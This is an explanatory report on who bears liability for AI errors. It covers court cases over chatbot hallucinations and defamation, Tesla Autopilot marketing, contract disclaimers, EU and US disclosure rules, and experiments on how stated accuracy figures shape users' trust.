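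Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent grounds for the ruling. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link to the lawsuit and had no information about the period when it was filed. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl learned the accusation was false within about an hour and a half and never published it.

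The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this would make even a careful developer liable for every error, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to prevent errors and warn users, and Walters did not rebut this. The third ground was damages, since Walters had admitted he suffered no actual loss.

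*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that there is no point in bringing this kind of lawsuit if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. The Georgia ruling doesn't establish that disclaimers alone are enough, because Riehl had received far more specific warnings than a standard notice that AI can make mistakes, and he already knew the foundation well from sitting on its board. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar builder and gets a confident answer has much less reason to doubt it.

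The blog also notes that judging OpenAI by industry practice is a problem because OpenAI, as the leading company, largely sets that practice. A smaller developer with less money to spend on preventing errors could find the same standard harder to meet.

As of November 15, 2026, 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of defamation disputes over AI, had found no report that Walters had appealed.

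### Stronger plaintiffs in the United States

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it lost customers because of false AI output. Its sales staff noticed canceled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers told the company they had read on Google that the state attorney general had sued it over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. The company alleges that Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results, cited several sources for the claim, none of which contained it.

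One customer canceled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the information was false, according to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. According to the post, the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears to have evidence of lost business and does not appear to be a public figure. A private plaintiff generally doesn't have to prove actual malice to recover proven losses, so whether Google knew the information was false would matter less than whether it took reasonable care.

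The courts have yet to decide whether Google defamed the company. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. 報新聞 found no later ruling on the merits.

In April 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August for an undisclosed sum, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations. In October he sued Google over 22 outputs, which included false accusations of rape and an invented criminal conviction.

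In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that its warnings would keep a reasonable person from relying on the outputs. The court refused in July. Judge Meghan Adams could not assess the warnings without knowing their wording, how prominent they were and whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. Adams also noted that Delaware law doesn't require a plaintiff to prove that the reader believed the statement, so a claim could survive even if the reader was skeptical, as Riehl was.

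Starbuck says he complained to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 outputs appeared. Those complaints could matter more than the disclaimers, because a company can learn of a particular error from a complaint, while a general warning shows only that it knows its product makes mistakes. If Google received the details and did nothing, Starbuck would have a better argument for actual malice than Walters had. The judge had not seen the letters, so it is unclear which statements they identified.

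Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. Google's AI was the source of both his figure for the number of people who received falsehoods about him, 2,843,917, and the allegation that Google had deliberately engineered it to be biased against him. Google objected that Starbuck wants the court to believe a system he accuses of constantly inventing things. Adams let the allegations stand because a Delaware plaintiff initially has to show only that a claim is possible. Claims Journal (2026) notes that the judge left the new questions about AI for later.

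### Google's AI Overviews in German courts

Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion in Delaware, that an AI output can be defamatory. In Germany it argued, more fundamentally, that the statements in its AI Overviews were not its own.

The case began when someone searched for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article about one of those companies, which didn't mention the publisher.

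In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich held on May 28 that Google was directly responsible for a false statement in AI-generated text. German law protects search engines that only link to other people's pages, usually until someone reports an obvious violation. The court found that this protection did not apply to text containing a newly worded evaluation of the search results and a connection found on none of the linked pages. Google could also check such text against its sources without contacting the people who wrote them. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

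Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a magazine cover, which has to be accurate because many people read nothing else. Nothing in the overview indicated that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed if everyone had to check all the links.

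The ruling is an interim injunction, so it prohibits the statements but awards no damages. Under German law, a plaintiff seeking this kind of injunction does not have to prove fault. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search results. It held that users understand the summaries to be drawn from other people's websites, and that Google only provides the technical framework. The law firm Grünecker prefers this approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), because treating every generated answer as the company's own could lead search engines to block too much. The two rulings do not directly conflict, since one concerned a company's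 reputation and the other commercial communication, but a higher court could still find it hard to accept both descriptions of what users understand.

### People who never saw the warning

A disclaimer can reach the person using the product, who may have accepted the terms of service and can decide whether to check an answer before acting on it. A pending case may test how much a disclaimer protects a developer when the harm is serious. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

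Wolf River, the subject of a false statement, had not agreed to anything when a potential customer searched for its name, and it could not check the answer before the customer read it. The warning helps Wolf River only if the customer takes it seriously, and how often people do is a separate empirical question.

Suppose 10,000 people read a false claim that a builder is facing a fraud lawsuit, and a warning leads 95 percent of them to ignore the claim or check it. The other 500 may still hire someone else. A court that asks only what a reasonable reader would have believed might consider those 500 careless and deny the builder compensation. The builder would then bear the loss because readers ignored a warning that the builder never saw.

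Disclaimers do not easily protect traditional publishers. A newspaper that accuses a builder of fraud can't escape liability by printing a notice that some of its articles may be wrong. Context can matter more for chatbots because users often ask them for fiction or speculation. An AI Overview above a list of search results looks more like an ordinary statement of fact.

Warnings should carry some weight, because developers would otherwise have less reason to provide them. A specific warning, such as a notice that the system could not open the document it is describing, can prevent harm to both the user and the person described. But the standard notice does little for someone who has found a false statement and wants it removed, and the company's complaint procedure matters more to that person. In the Munich case, the publisher emailed a complaint to Google, which replied that it could not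 process complaints sent to that address and referred the publisher to an online form. Three weeks after the publisher's lawyers first wrote, Google asked for more information.

### Tesla and the name "Autopilot"

The fullest example of marketing affecting who is at fault involves a driving system rather than false text. Tesla's Autopilot can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to supervise it. In April 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His Tesla went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

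McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake. Lawyers for Angulo and for Benavides Leon's family told the jury that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to appeal, as it had already said it would.

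The verdict does not show how much of Tesla's share was due to the marketing. The jury decided claims about defective design and inadequate warnings, and it did not explain its percentages. Before the trial, Bloom had dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation, the same kind of claim that Moffatt's case was based on. The marketing still mattered as evidence because it helped explain why a driver might expect the system to do more than it could.

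A promise of reliability can therefore shift some responsibility to the company even if the user was careless. McGee still bore most of the fault. The people he hit had not bought the car or read its manual, so warnings to the driver could protect them only if he followed them.

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and with a description of trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's website also stated that drivers had to supervise the features, but the department argued that this notice contradicted the advertising without correcting it.

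In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was misleading, but gave the company time to change the marketing before any suspension of its license to sell cars. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep its license. Tesla also sued to overturn the finding. The department did not need to prove that the name had caused a crash, but the Miami plaintiffs had to connect Tesla's conduct to a particular death.

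### Who carries the risk under the contracts

A single AI answer may pass through several companies before it reaches the person who relies on it. Each can use a contract to pass responsibility along. Suppose a software company builds a legal research product on another company's language model and sells it to a law firm:

| Party | What it tells the next party | What it risks if the output is false |
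|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Outputs may be wrong, so check them | Often little under the contract, because the terms limit its liability |
| Deployer selling the legal product | The product gives reliable answers | Claims by customers and action by regulators over its advertising |
| Lawyer using the product | The cases in this court filing support my argument | Sanctions from the court and a claim by the client |

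OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 required users to evaluate an output's accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. They also limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Business customers usually have separate terms, but these can also make the customer responsible for checking outputs.

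The deployer may then promise more in its advertising than the developer has promised the deployer. If a customer suffers a loss, the deployer may have to compensate the customer and be unable to recover the money from the developer. *Moffatt* shows the first part of this problem. Air Canada's customer had no reason to know who had built the chatbot or what that company had told the airline about it.

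Courts hold lawyers responsible for AI errors in their filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted the answer that it was. The judge saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must still make sure their filings are accurate.

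Using specialist products doesn't remove that duty. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), lawyers used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline for a brief. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. A court-appointed official ordered the two law firms to pay $31,100 of the other side's costs. The decision doesn't show which product introduced each error, so it is not evidence that the specialist products invented cases.

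Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries treat such errors as failures of professional checking, not as excusable mistakes by a tool. This is reasonable, because the judge and the other side rely on the lawyer's signature and have no contract with the software company. But a sanction settles only whether the lawyer breached a duty to the court, not whether the seller misled the lawyer.

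The contract may limit how much a lawyer can recover from the seller. If it caps liability at 12 months' fees, a subscriber paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, far less than the *Lacey* sanction. The lawyer's own failure to check the output would also weaken the claim.

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most US states have adopted for sales of goods, a factual promise about a product can become an express warranty. A general disclaimer can't cancel that warranty if the two can't reasonably be read together. A seller whose contract promises 98 percent accuracy would therefore struggle to rely on another clause disclaiming any promise about accuracy. Sellers can reduce this risk by putting the figure only in their advertisements and stating in the contract that it is the whole agreement. Whether the code covers online software at all is also often disputed.

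Such clauses bind only the parties to the contract, so they don't bind a person whom the output falsely accuses. They also don't prevent the FTC from acting against the advertisement, although the agency does not treat ordinary hallucinations as deception in themselves.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive limits companies' ability to avoid responsibility through contracts. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

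A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. Advertising can therefore count against a company. If a company advertises a symptom checker as able to recognize emergencies, people are entitled to expect more safety from it than from an app that offers general health information.

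Warnings are also part of a product's presentation, but the directive's preamble states that they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. It treats some misuse as foreseeable, such as mistakes made through lack of concentration, so a company could not automatically defend an unsafe product by pointing to a warning to stay alert. The directive also bars companies from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability under it to an injured person.

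The directive would also treat a case like Benavides differently. If a defective product and a third party's carelessness together injure someone, the third party's share does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A manufacturer in Tesla's position could therefore have to pay all the compensation and then seek a contribution from the driver under national law. If the careless user is the person injured, however, a court may reduce or refuse their compensation.

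The directive does not cover most losses from false text. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and invasions of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves, so Moffatt's overpriced tickets and a lawyer's fine would not qualify. Only individuals can claim, so Wolf River could not use the directive even if it were a European company.

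Even when someone is physically injured, it may be hard to decide whether AI-generated text counts as a product. The preamble states that information is not a product, and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. A dosage app that calculates the wrong amount looks like faulty software, but a general chatbot that repeats bad medical advice could look more like a book. Courts will have to decide how to classify generated text, and the answer may depend on whether the company presented the system as a medical tool or as a general assistant.

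### Who should pay for the error

One position is that the party with the best information should pay. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, makes the related argument that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Air Canada knew its refund policy and could correct the chatbot once for everyone. If 10,000 customers each spent five minutes checking the chatbot's answer, the checks would take more than 800 hours in total.

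The best-informed party varies from case to case. A developer may know how often its model invents court cases without knowing that a lawyer is about to file one. The lawyer can look up ten citations in an hour and knows how much depends on them. The deployer may be the only company that knows both the model's limitations and what its customers use the product for. A rule that always made the developer pay would give deployers and users too little reason to be careful.

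The argument that users must verify outputs is strongest for professionals who have the skill and a duty to check. Making users responsible for checking also addresses the Georgia court's concern that developers could not offer general-purpose models at all if they had to pay for every mistake. The argument is weaker for an ordinary customer who asks a company about its own rules, because the company is where the customer would naturally check. Relying on users to verify outputs does not help a person who is the subject of a false answer, because someone else decides whether to check it.

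Others object that a company should not be able to both advertise reliability and disclaim it. The Munich judges and the California regulator both used versions of this argument. But an accuracy claim and a warning can both be honest. A tool that is right 98 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of 50, and users should know that.

A warning contradicts the advertising when following it would remove the advertised benefit. A legal software company can promise to find relevant cases in seconds and still tell lawyers to read them before filing without contradicting itself. Selling "hallucination-free" citations while telling lawyers to check that each case exists is much harder to defend, because that check is part of the work they paid to avoid.

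## Rules that require companies to disclose accuracy or error

Advertising law mostly governs what companies choose to say, so a seller that publishes no accuracy figure has little to prove. A smaller group of rules requires companies to disclose something whether they want to or not. Those rules impose three different duties, which people often confuse. For an app that suggests what might be causing a patient's symptoms, the duties could produce these notices:

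| Duty | Example of a notice | What the user learns about reliability |
|---|---|---|
| State a measured accuracy level | "In a 2026 test on 2,000 patient records, the app named the right condition in 84 percent" | How often it was right, and on what |
| Warn that outputs may be wrong | "Answers may contain errors. Check with a doctor." | That errors happen, but not how often |
| Disclose the use of AI | "You are chatting with an AI system" | Nothing directly |

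### Accuracy figures under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies to disclose measured accuracy figures only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are mainly AI systems for sensitive uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it gives wrong answers. Workado's detector, as sold to marketers, would probably not have been high-risk, but a detector sold to schools to catch cheating in tests might be.

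Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum percentage. Developers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds requirements that would have caused problems for Workado. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the instructions must give the accuracy that the developer tested and that "can be expected", along with any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups of people. Article 9 requires developers to define their metrics and thresholds before testing, so they can't choose the most favorable measure afterward.

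The instructions are for deployers. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool receives the accuracy figure but doesn't have to give it to a loan applicant. The applicant has other rights, such as being told that the bank used the tool. The applicant may still be able to find the figure, because developers of most Annex III systems must upload their instructions to a public EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

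None of these accuracy duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for AI in regulated products were postponed from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the slow setup of national oversight, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

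### The American label for clinical software

The United States already has a disclosure rule for hospital software, but it is about to end. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to supply 31 "source attributes". These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performs.

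HTI-1 requires developers to report performance on data from the same source as the training data separately from performance on data from elsewhere. A developer with no outside results can say so. That is also useful for a hospital to know, because a tool may be much less accurate than its maker advertised, as the sepsis prediction tool was.

ONC proposed to remove these "model card" requirements as part of a broader deregulatory rule, HTI-5, which would have abolished 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The California Attorney General (2026) opposed removing the cards in a letter that compared them to nutrition labels. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the final rule abolished only 14 criteria but still removed the model cards. It also removed developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.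 The changes take effect on December 28, 2026.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the agency reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that responsibility for algorithm safety lay with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal nondiscrimination rule. The agency estimates savings of $1.55 billion from all of HTI-5, so the figure does not show what the model cards cost.

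Most commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. This is a good answer to the complaint about busy clinicians. A nurse on a night shift has no use for a description of training data, but a purchasing committee can read it once and reject a tool that would otherwise affect thousands of patients. HTI-1 also allowed a link to the information, so it didn't have to fill a clinician's screen, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

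Many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which weakens the agency's appeal to other regulators. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group probably has the bargaining power to get it, but a small rural hospital may not, or may not know what to ask for. Some sellers also have separate duties to disclose, such as those Pieces Technologies agreed to in Texas.

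### Italy's cases against chatbot companies

The Italian Competition Authority, which also enforces consumer law, has focused on warnings about errors rather than accuracy figures. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into the Chinese developer DeepSeek for allegedly failing to tell users clearly that its chatbot could give inaccurate, misleading or invented answers. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the authority relied on Articles 20 to 22 of Italy's Consumer Code, which ban unfair commercial practices. Because the ban covers misleading omissions, the authority could bring the case without finding a false accuracy claim.

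The authority closed the case in January 2026 in return for binding commitments. DeepSeek agreed to put a permanent banner in Italian below the box where users type. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, the banner tells users to "always verify the accuracy of the responses". DeepSeek must also warn people before they register, and it promised to invest in technology that reduces hallucinations. The authority accepted that no current technology can prevent them entirely.

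Similar cases followed against the French developer Mistral and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. In April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had closed all three cases without finding a violation. Mistral and NOVA AI also agreed to permanent warnings. NOVA AI must explain that it only passes on each chatbot's answers and does not combine or process them, because users might otherwise think the app checks one chatbot against another.

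The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* describes the commitments as a benchmark for adequate disclosure. They bind only these three companies, though other developers can copy them to reduce the risk of an investigation. The authority's announcement mentions no requirement to publish error rates and no target for DeepSeek's promised improvements, so Italian users are warned that each chatbot can be wrong but can't compare how often.

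### Why fine print fails

The Italian authority specified where the warnings must appear and in which language. American regulators instead use a "clear and conspicuous" standard, which applies when an advertisement would mislead people without a disclosure, or when a law or FTC order requires one.

FTC orders typically require a disclosure to be "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Written text must stand out through its size, contrast and position, and a spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure. Online, the disclosure must be unavoidable, so a company can't put it behind a link. Nothing else in the advertisement may contradict the disclosure.

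In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a federal appeals court considered a company that mailed people checks for about $3.50. Under the fine print on the back, anyone who cashed the check signed up for a monthly internet service. About 225,000 people and small businesses received bills for the service, and fewer than 1 percent of them ever logged on. The court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the fine print was true, because it gave the overall impression that the check was a refund or rebate.

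If Workado had added a footnote to its 98 percent claim saying that the test used research abstracts, many buyers would have missed it, and some who read it would not have understood why it mattered. Changing the claim itself to "98 percent accurate on research abstracts, not tested on marketing copy" would have solved both problems, but it would have sold fewer subscriptions. A more prominent disclosure can't fix a claim like "hallucination-free", because a warning about hallucinations contradicts it.

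A chatbot user may see a warning at registration and rely on a wrong answer months later. A permanent banner keeps the warning visible, but people may stop noticing it. The standard covers whether people can see and understand a disclosure, but only experiments can show whether they act on it.

### Notices that only disclose the use of AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to many more products than the accuracy rules and has been in force since August 2, 2026. Developers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, generators already on the market by August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to comply with the marking rule. Organizations that use AI to make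 deepfakes generally have to disclose that the content is artificial.

Article 50 does not require anyone to measure accuracy, publish an error rate or warn that an answer may be false. A chatbot needs the same notice however often it is wrong. A company can therefore comply with Article 50 and still mislead customers about how reliable its product is.

Some American states have similar rules for health care. California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic, hospital or doctor's office produces with generative AI. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the start of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at both the beginning and the end of an audio message. Appointment reminders and bills are exempt. A Texas law that took effect in January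 2026 requires health care providers who use AI in a patient's care to tell the patient.

California also exempts any message that a licensed health care provider has read and reviewed. If an AI-generated message reports a normal blood test, the clinic must include the notice unless, for example, a nurse has checked the message first. The exemption makes sense if the nurse catches the errors, but the law doesn't require anyone to measure how often that happens. Patients can't learn from the notice whether the system makes a mistake in one message out of 50 or one in 5,000, although the contact details at least give them a way to check.

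### Should accuracy figures be mandatory?

A duty to publish figures would also reach sellers that now make no measurable claim. Buyers of AI products may not be suspicious enough of these sellers, especially if they don't know that a seller could have measured its error rate. Participants in a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) were not suspicious enough of silence. The experiment tested an argument economists have made since the early 1980s, that sellers of good products will disclose their quality and buyers will then assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. If that were so, a duty to disclose should be unnecessary.

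Mandatory disclosure can also reduce duplicated testing. If 500 hospitals are considering the same tool, it takes less work for the developer to test it properly once than for each hospital to start from scratch. The hospitals would still need to check how the tool performs on their own patients, but they would have a figure to compare their results with.

Results from actual use can reveal things that a developer's test misses. In a six-state Medicare pilot, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62 percent of requests in Texas, and that human review raised the share to 84 percent. Reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong about all 22, because it may have left doubtful cases for people to decide. Still, a doctor submitting a request would want to know how often reviewers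 approve requests that the AI did not. The public learned of problems in the pilot partly through a lawsuit for government records.

The main objection to mandatory figures is that a single number can mislead when performance varies by task. Imagine that a company tests a tool for transcribing medical appointments on 1,000 recordings:

| Recordings | Number tested | Transcripts without a serious error |
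|---|---|---|
| One patient and one doctor | 900 | 882 (98%) |
| Several people talking | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 942 (94%) |

The company could truthfully declare 94 percent accuracy. But in a children's clinic, where a parent joins the conversation in perhaps four out of five appointments, the tool would produce an accurate transcript only about 68 percent of the time. A clinic that relied on the 94 percent figure might be worse off than one that had no figure and tested the tool itself.

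This is a strong argument against requiring only an overall score, but a weaker one against requiring figures at all, because the table would give the children's clinic what it needs. Article 13 moves in this direction by requiring developers to describe the circumstances that affect accuracy, but it gives them considerable freedom in how they do so. Two developers could use different metrics and test cases, making their products hard for a buyer to compare. A common official test would make comparison easier, but developers might tune their products to it.

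American fuel economy labels show a possible compromise, with a standard test and separate figures for city and highway driving. That works because cars all do roughly the same job. Regulators could probably design something similar for sepsis alerts or tools that detect AI-written text. But a general chatbot answers questions about tax, medicine and cooking, so its overall score would depend mostly on how many questions of each kind the tester chose. For such products, it seems more sensible to require figures only for the uses the company promotes.

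Detailed figures also require larger tests. If only 20 of the recordings had included several speakers and the tool had transcribed 12 of them correctly, its accuracy on them would still be 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 36 to 81 percent.

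## How a stated accuracy figure changes what users do

The FTC presumes that an accuracy figure matters to buyers, so it normally doesn't have to prove that anybody acted on one. Researchers can test that presumption by telling some people that an AI system is 60 percent accurate and others that it is 90 percent accurate, giving everyone the same advice from it, and counting how often each group follows the advice. If the group told 90 percent follows it more often, the figure caused the difference.

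*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. It counts only disagreements because someone who ignores the AI will still often agree with it by coincidence. The paper also separates the mistake of following the AI too often or too rarely overall from the mistake of failing to tell which of its answers are wrong. An accuracy figure mainly helps users avoid the first mistake. An editor who reads that a detector is "98 percent accurate" can judge roughly how much to trust it, but not which two texts in 100 it gets wrong.

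### Predicting second dates

The early experiments, from 2018 to 2022, mostly used simple models that gave one of two answers. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) recruited 1,994 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one of the daters wanted to meet the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the model was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate and gave others no figure.

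Participants told that the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate switched to its answer more often than those told 60 or 70 percent or given no figure. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80 percent of the first 20 dates. The stated figure still affected switching after this feedback, but it explained 1.4 percent of the variation, down from about 6 percent before. Paying people 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

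The stated figures were all true. The researchers had built four models that scored 60, 70, 90 and 95 percent on a separate set of 500 daters but made identical predictions about the 40 dates. Real test results therefore led people to trust some models more than others on dates where all four were equally accurate. A sound test can mislead a buyer in the same way if it used a different kind of text from the buyer's own.

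Two follow-up experiments tested whether a stated accuracy figure still affects people after they learn that the model has performed poorly. In one, with 757 people, the model was right on only 55 percent of the first 20 dates for half of the participants. Once those participants knew this, whether they had been told 60 or 90 percent had no detectable effect. But in the other, with 1,042 people and stated figures further apart (50 and 90 percent), the figure still had an effect even after a 55 percent result.

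Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave 1,224 people the same task and showed a confidence score with each prediction. Before people saw any results, stating an accuracy of 90 percent instead of 60 percent raised the switching rate by 5.5 percentage points for a model that was right on 55 percent of the first 20 dates. The confidence scores changed how accurate people believed the predictions were but, unlike the stated accuracy, had no reliable effect on whether people followed them.

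### A claim of 50 percent

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Without help they were right 51 percent of the time. Showing them the machine's predictions raised this to 62 percent, and also telling them, truthfully, that the machine was about 87 percent accurate raised it to 75 percent.

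The researchers then understated the machine's accuracy as 70, 60 or 50 percent without changing its predictions. They measured trust as the share of reviews on which people gave the machine's answer. Trust fell only slightly as the figure fell, and people who were told "50 percent" still trusted the machine more than people who were given no figure. This is odd, because half the reviews were fake, so a coin toss would also be right 50 percent of the time.

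Another group read that 50 percent accuracy "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". This explanation lowered trust by about 10 percent, to a level the researchers could not distinguish from that of people given no figure. Lai and Tan connect the result to earlier findings that people, including doctors, struggle to act on percentages. Any figure may also make a system look tested, and picturing five failures in ten may undo that impression.

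A seller could use the same method by writing "98 percent accurate, so wrong about 2 times in 100". The experiment tested frequency explanations only for 50 and 60 percent, so the effect on a high figure is unknown. It also shows that understating accuracy can lead to more mistakes. The machine was much better at this task than the participants, so those who trusted it less made more errors.

### Swapped labels

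In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) asked people to decide whether a face was real or computer-generated. Some used an AI that was right 60 percent of the time, and others used one that was right 90 percent of the time. The researchers told half of each group the other AI's accuracy figure. Each row of the table represents 50 people.

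| AI's true accuracy | Accuracy people were told | Agreement with the AI | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.4% | 65.2% |

Participants agreed with each AI 3 to 4 points more when it had the higher accuracy label, but individuals differed so much that either gap could be due to chance. The inflated label did no visible harm, since people who used the weaker AI were slightly more accurate when they overestimated it.

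People agreed more with the better AI whatever its label, and Boyd and colleagues conclude that users partly sense how good a system is. Some of that difference would appear even if users ignored the AI. Participants working alone were right about 56 percent of the time, so if their errors were unrelated to the AI's, their own answers would match the better AI's on about 55 percent of faces and the weaker one's on about 51 percent.

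Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, varied only the description of the advice. Participants dated 32 paintings to an art period, marking their confidence on a slider before and after receiving advice that was right about 77 percent of the time. The researchers described the advice as 65 percent accurate to 103 people, 80 percent to 147 and 95 percent to 104. No participant learned which answers were right.

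The paper analyzes what made people change their answers within each group, but doesn't compare how often the three groups followed the advice. In the 65 and 80 percent groups, people were more likely to respond to advice that expressed more confidence. This effect was weaker in the 95 percent group and not statistically significant. Perhaps people who think a system is almost always right stop looking for signs of doubt, but the difference between the groups is small enough to be due to chance.

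### How many extra mistakes

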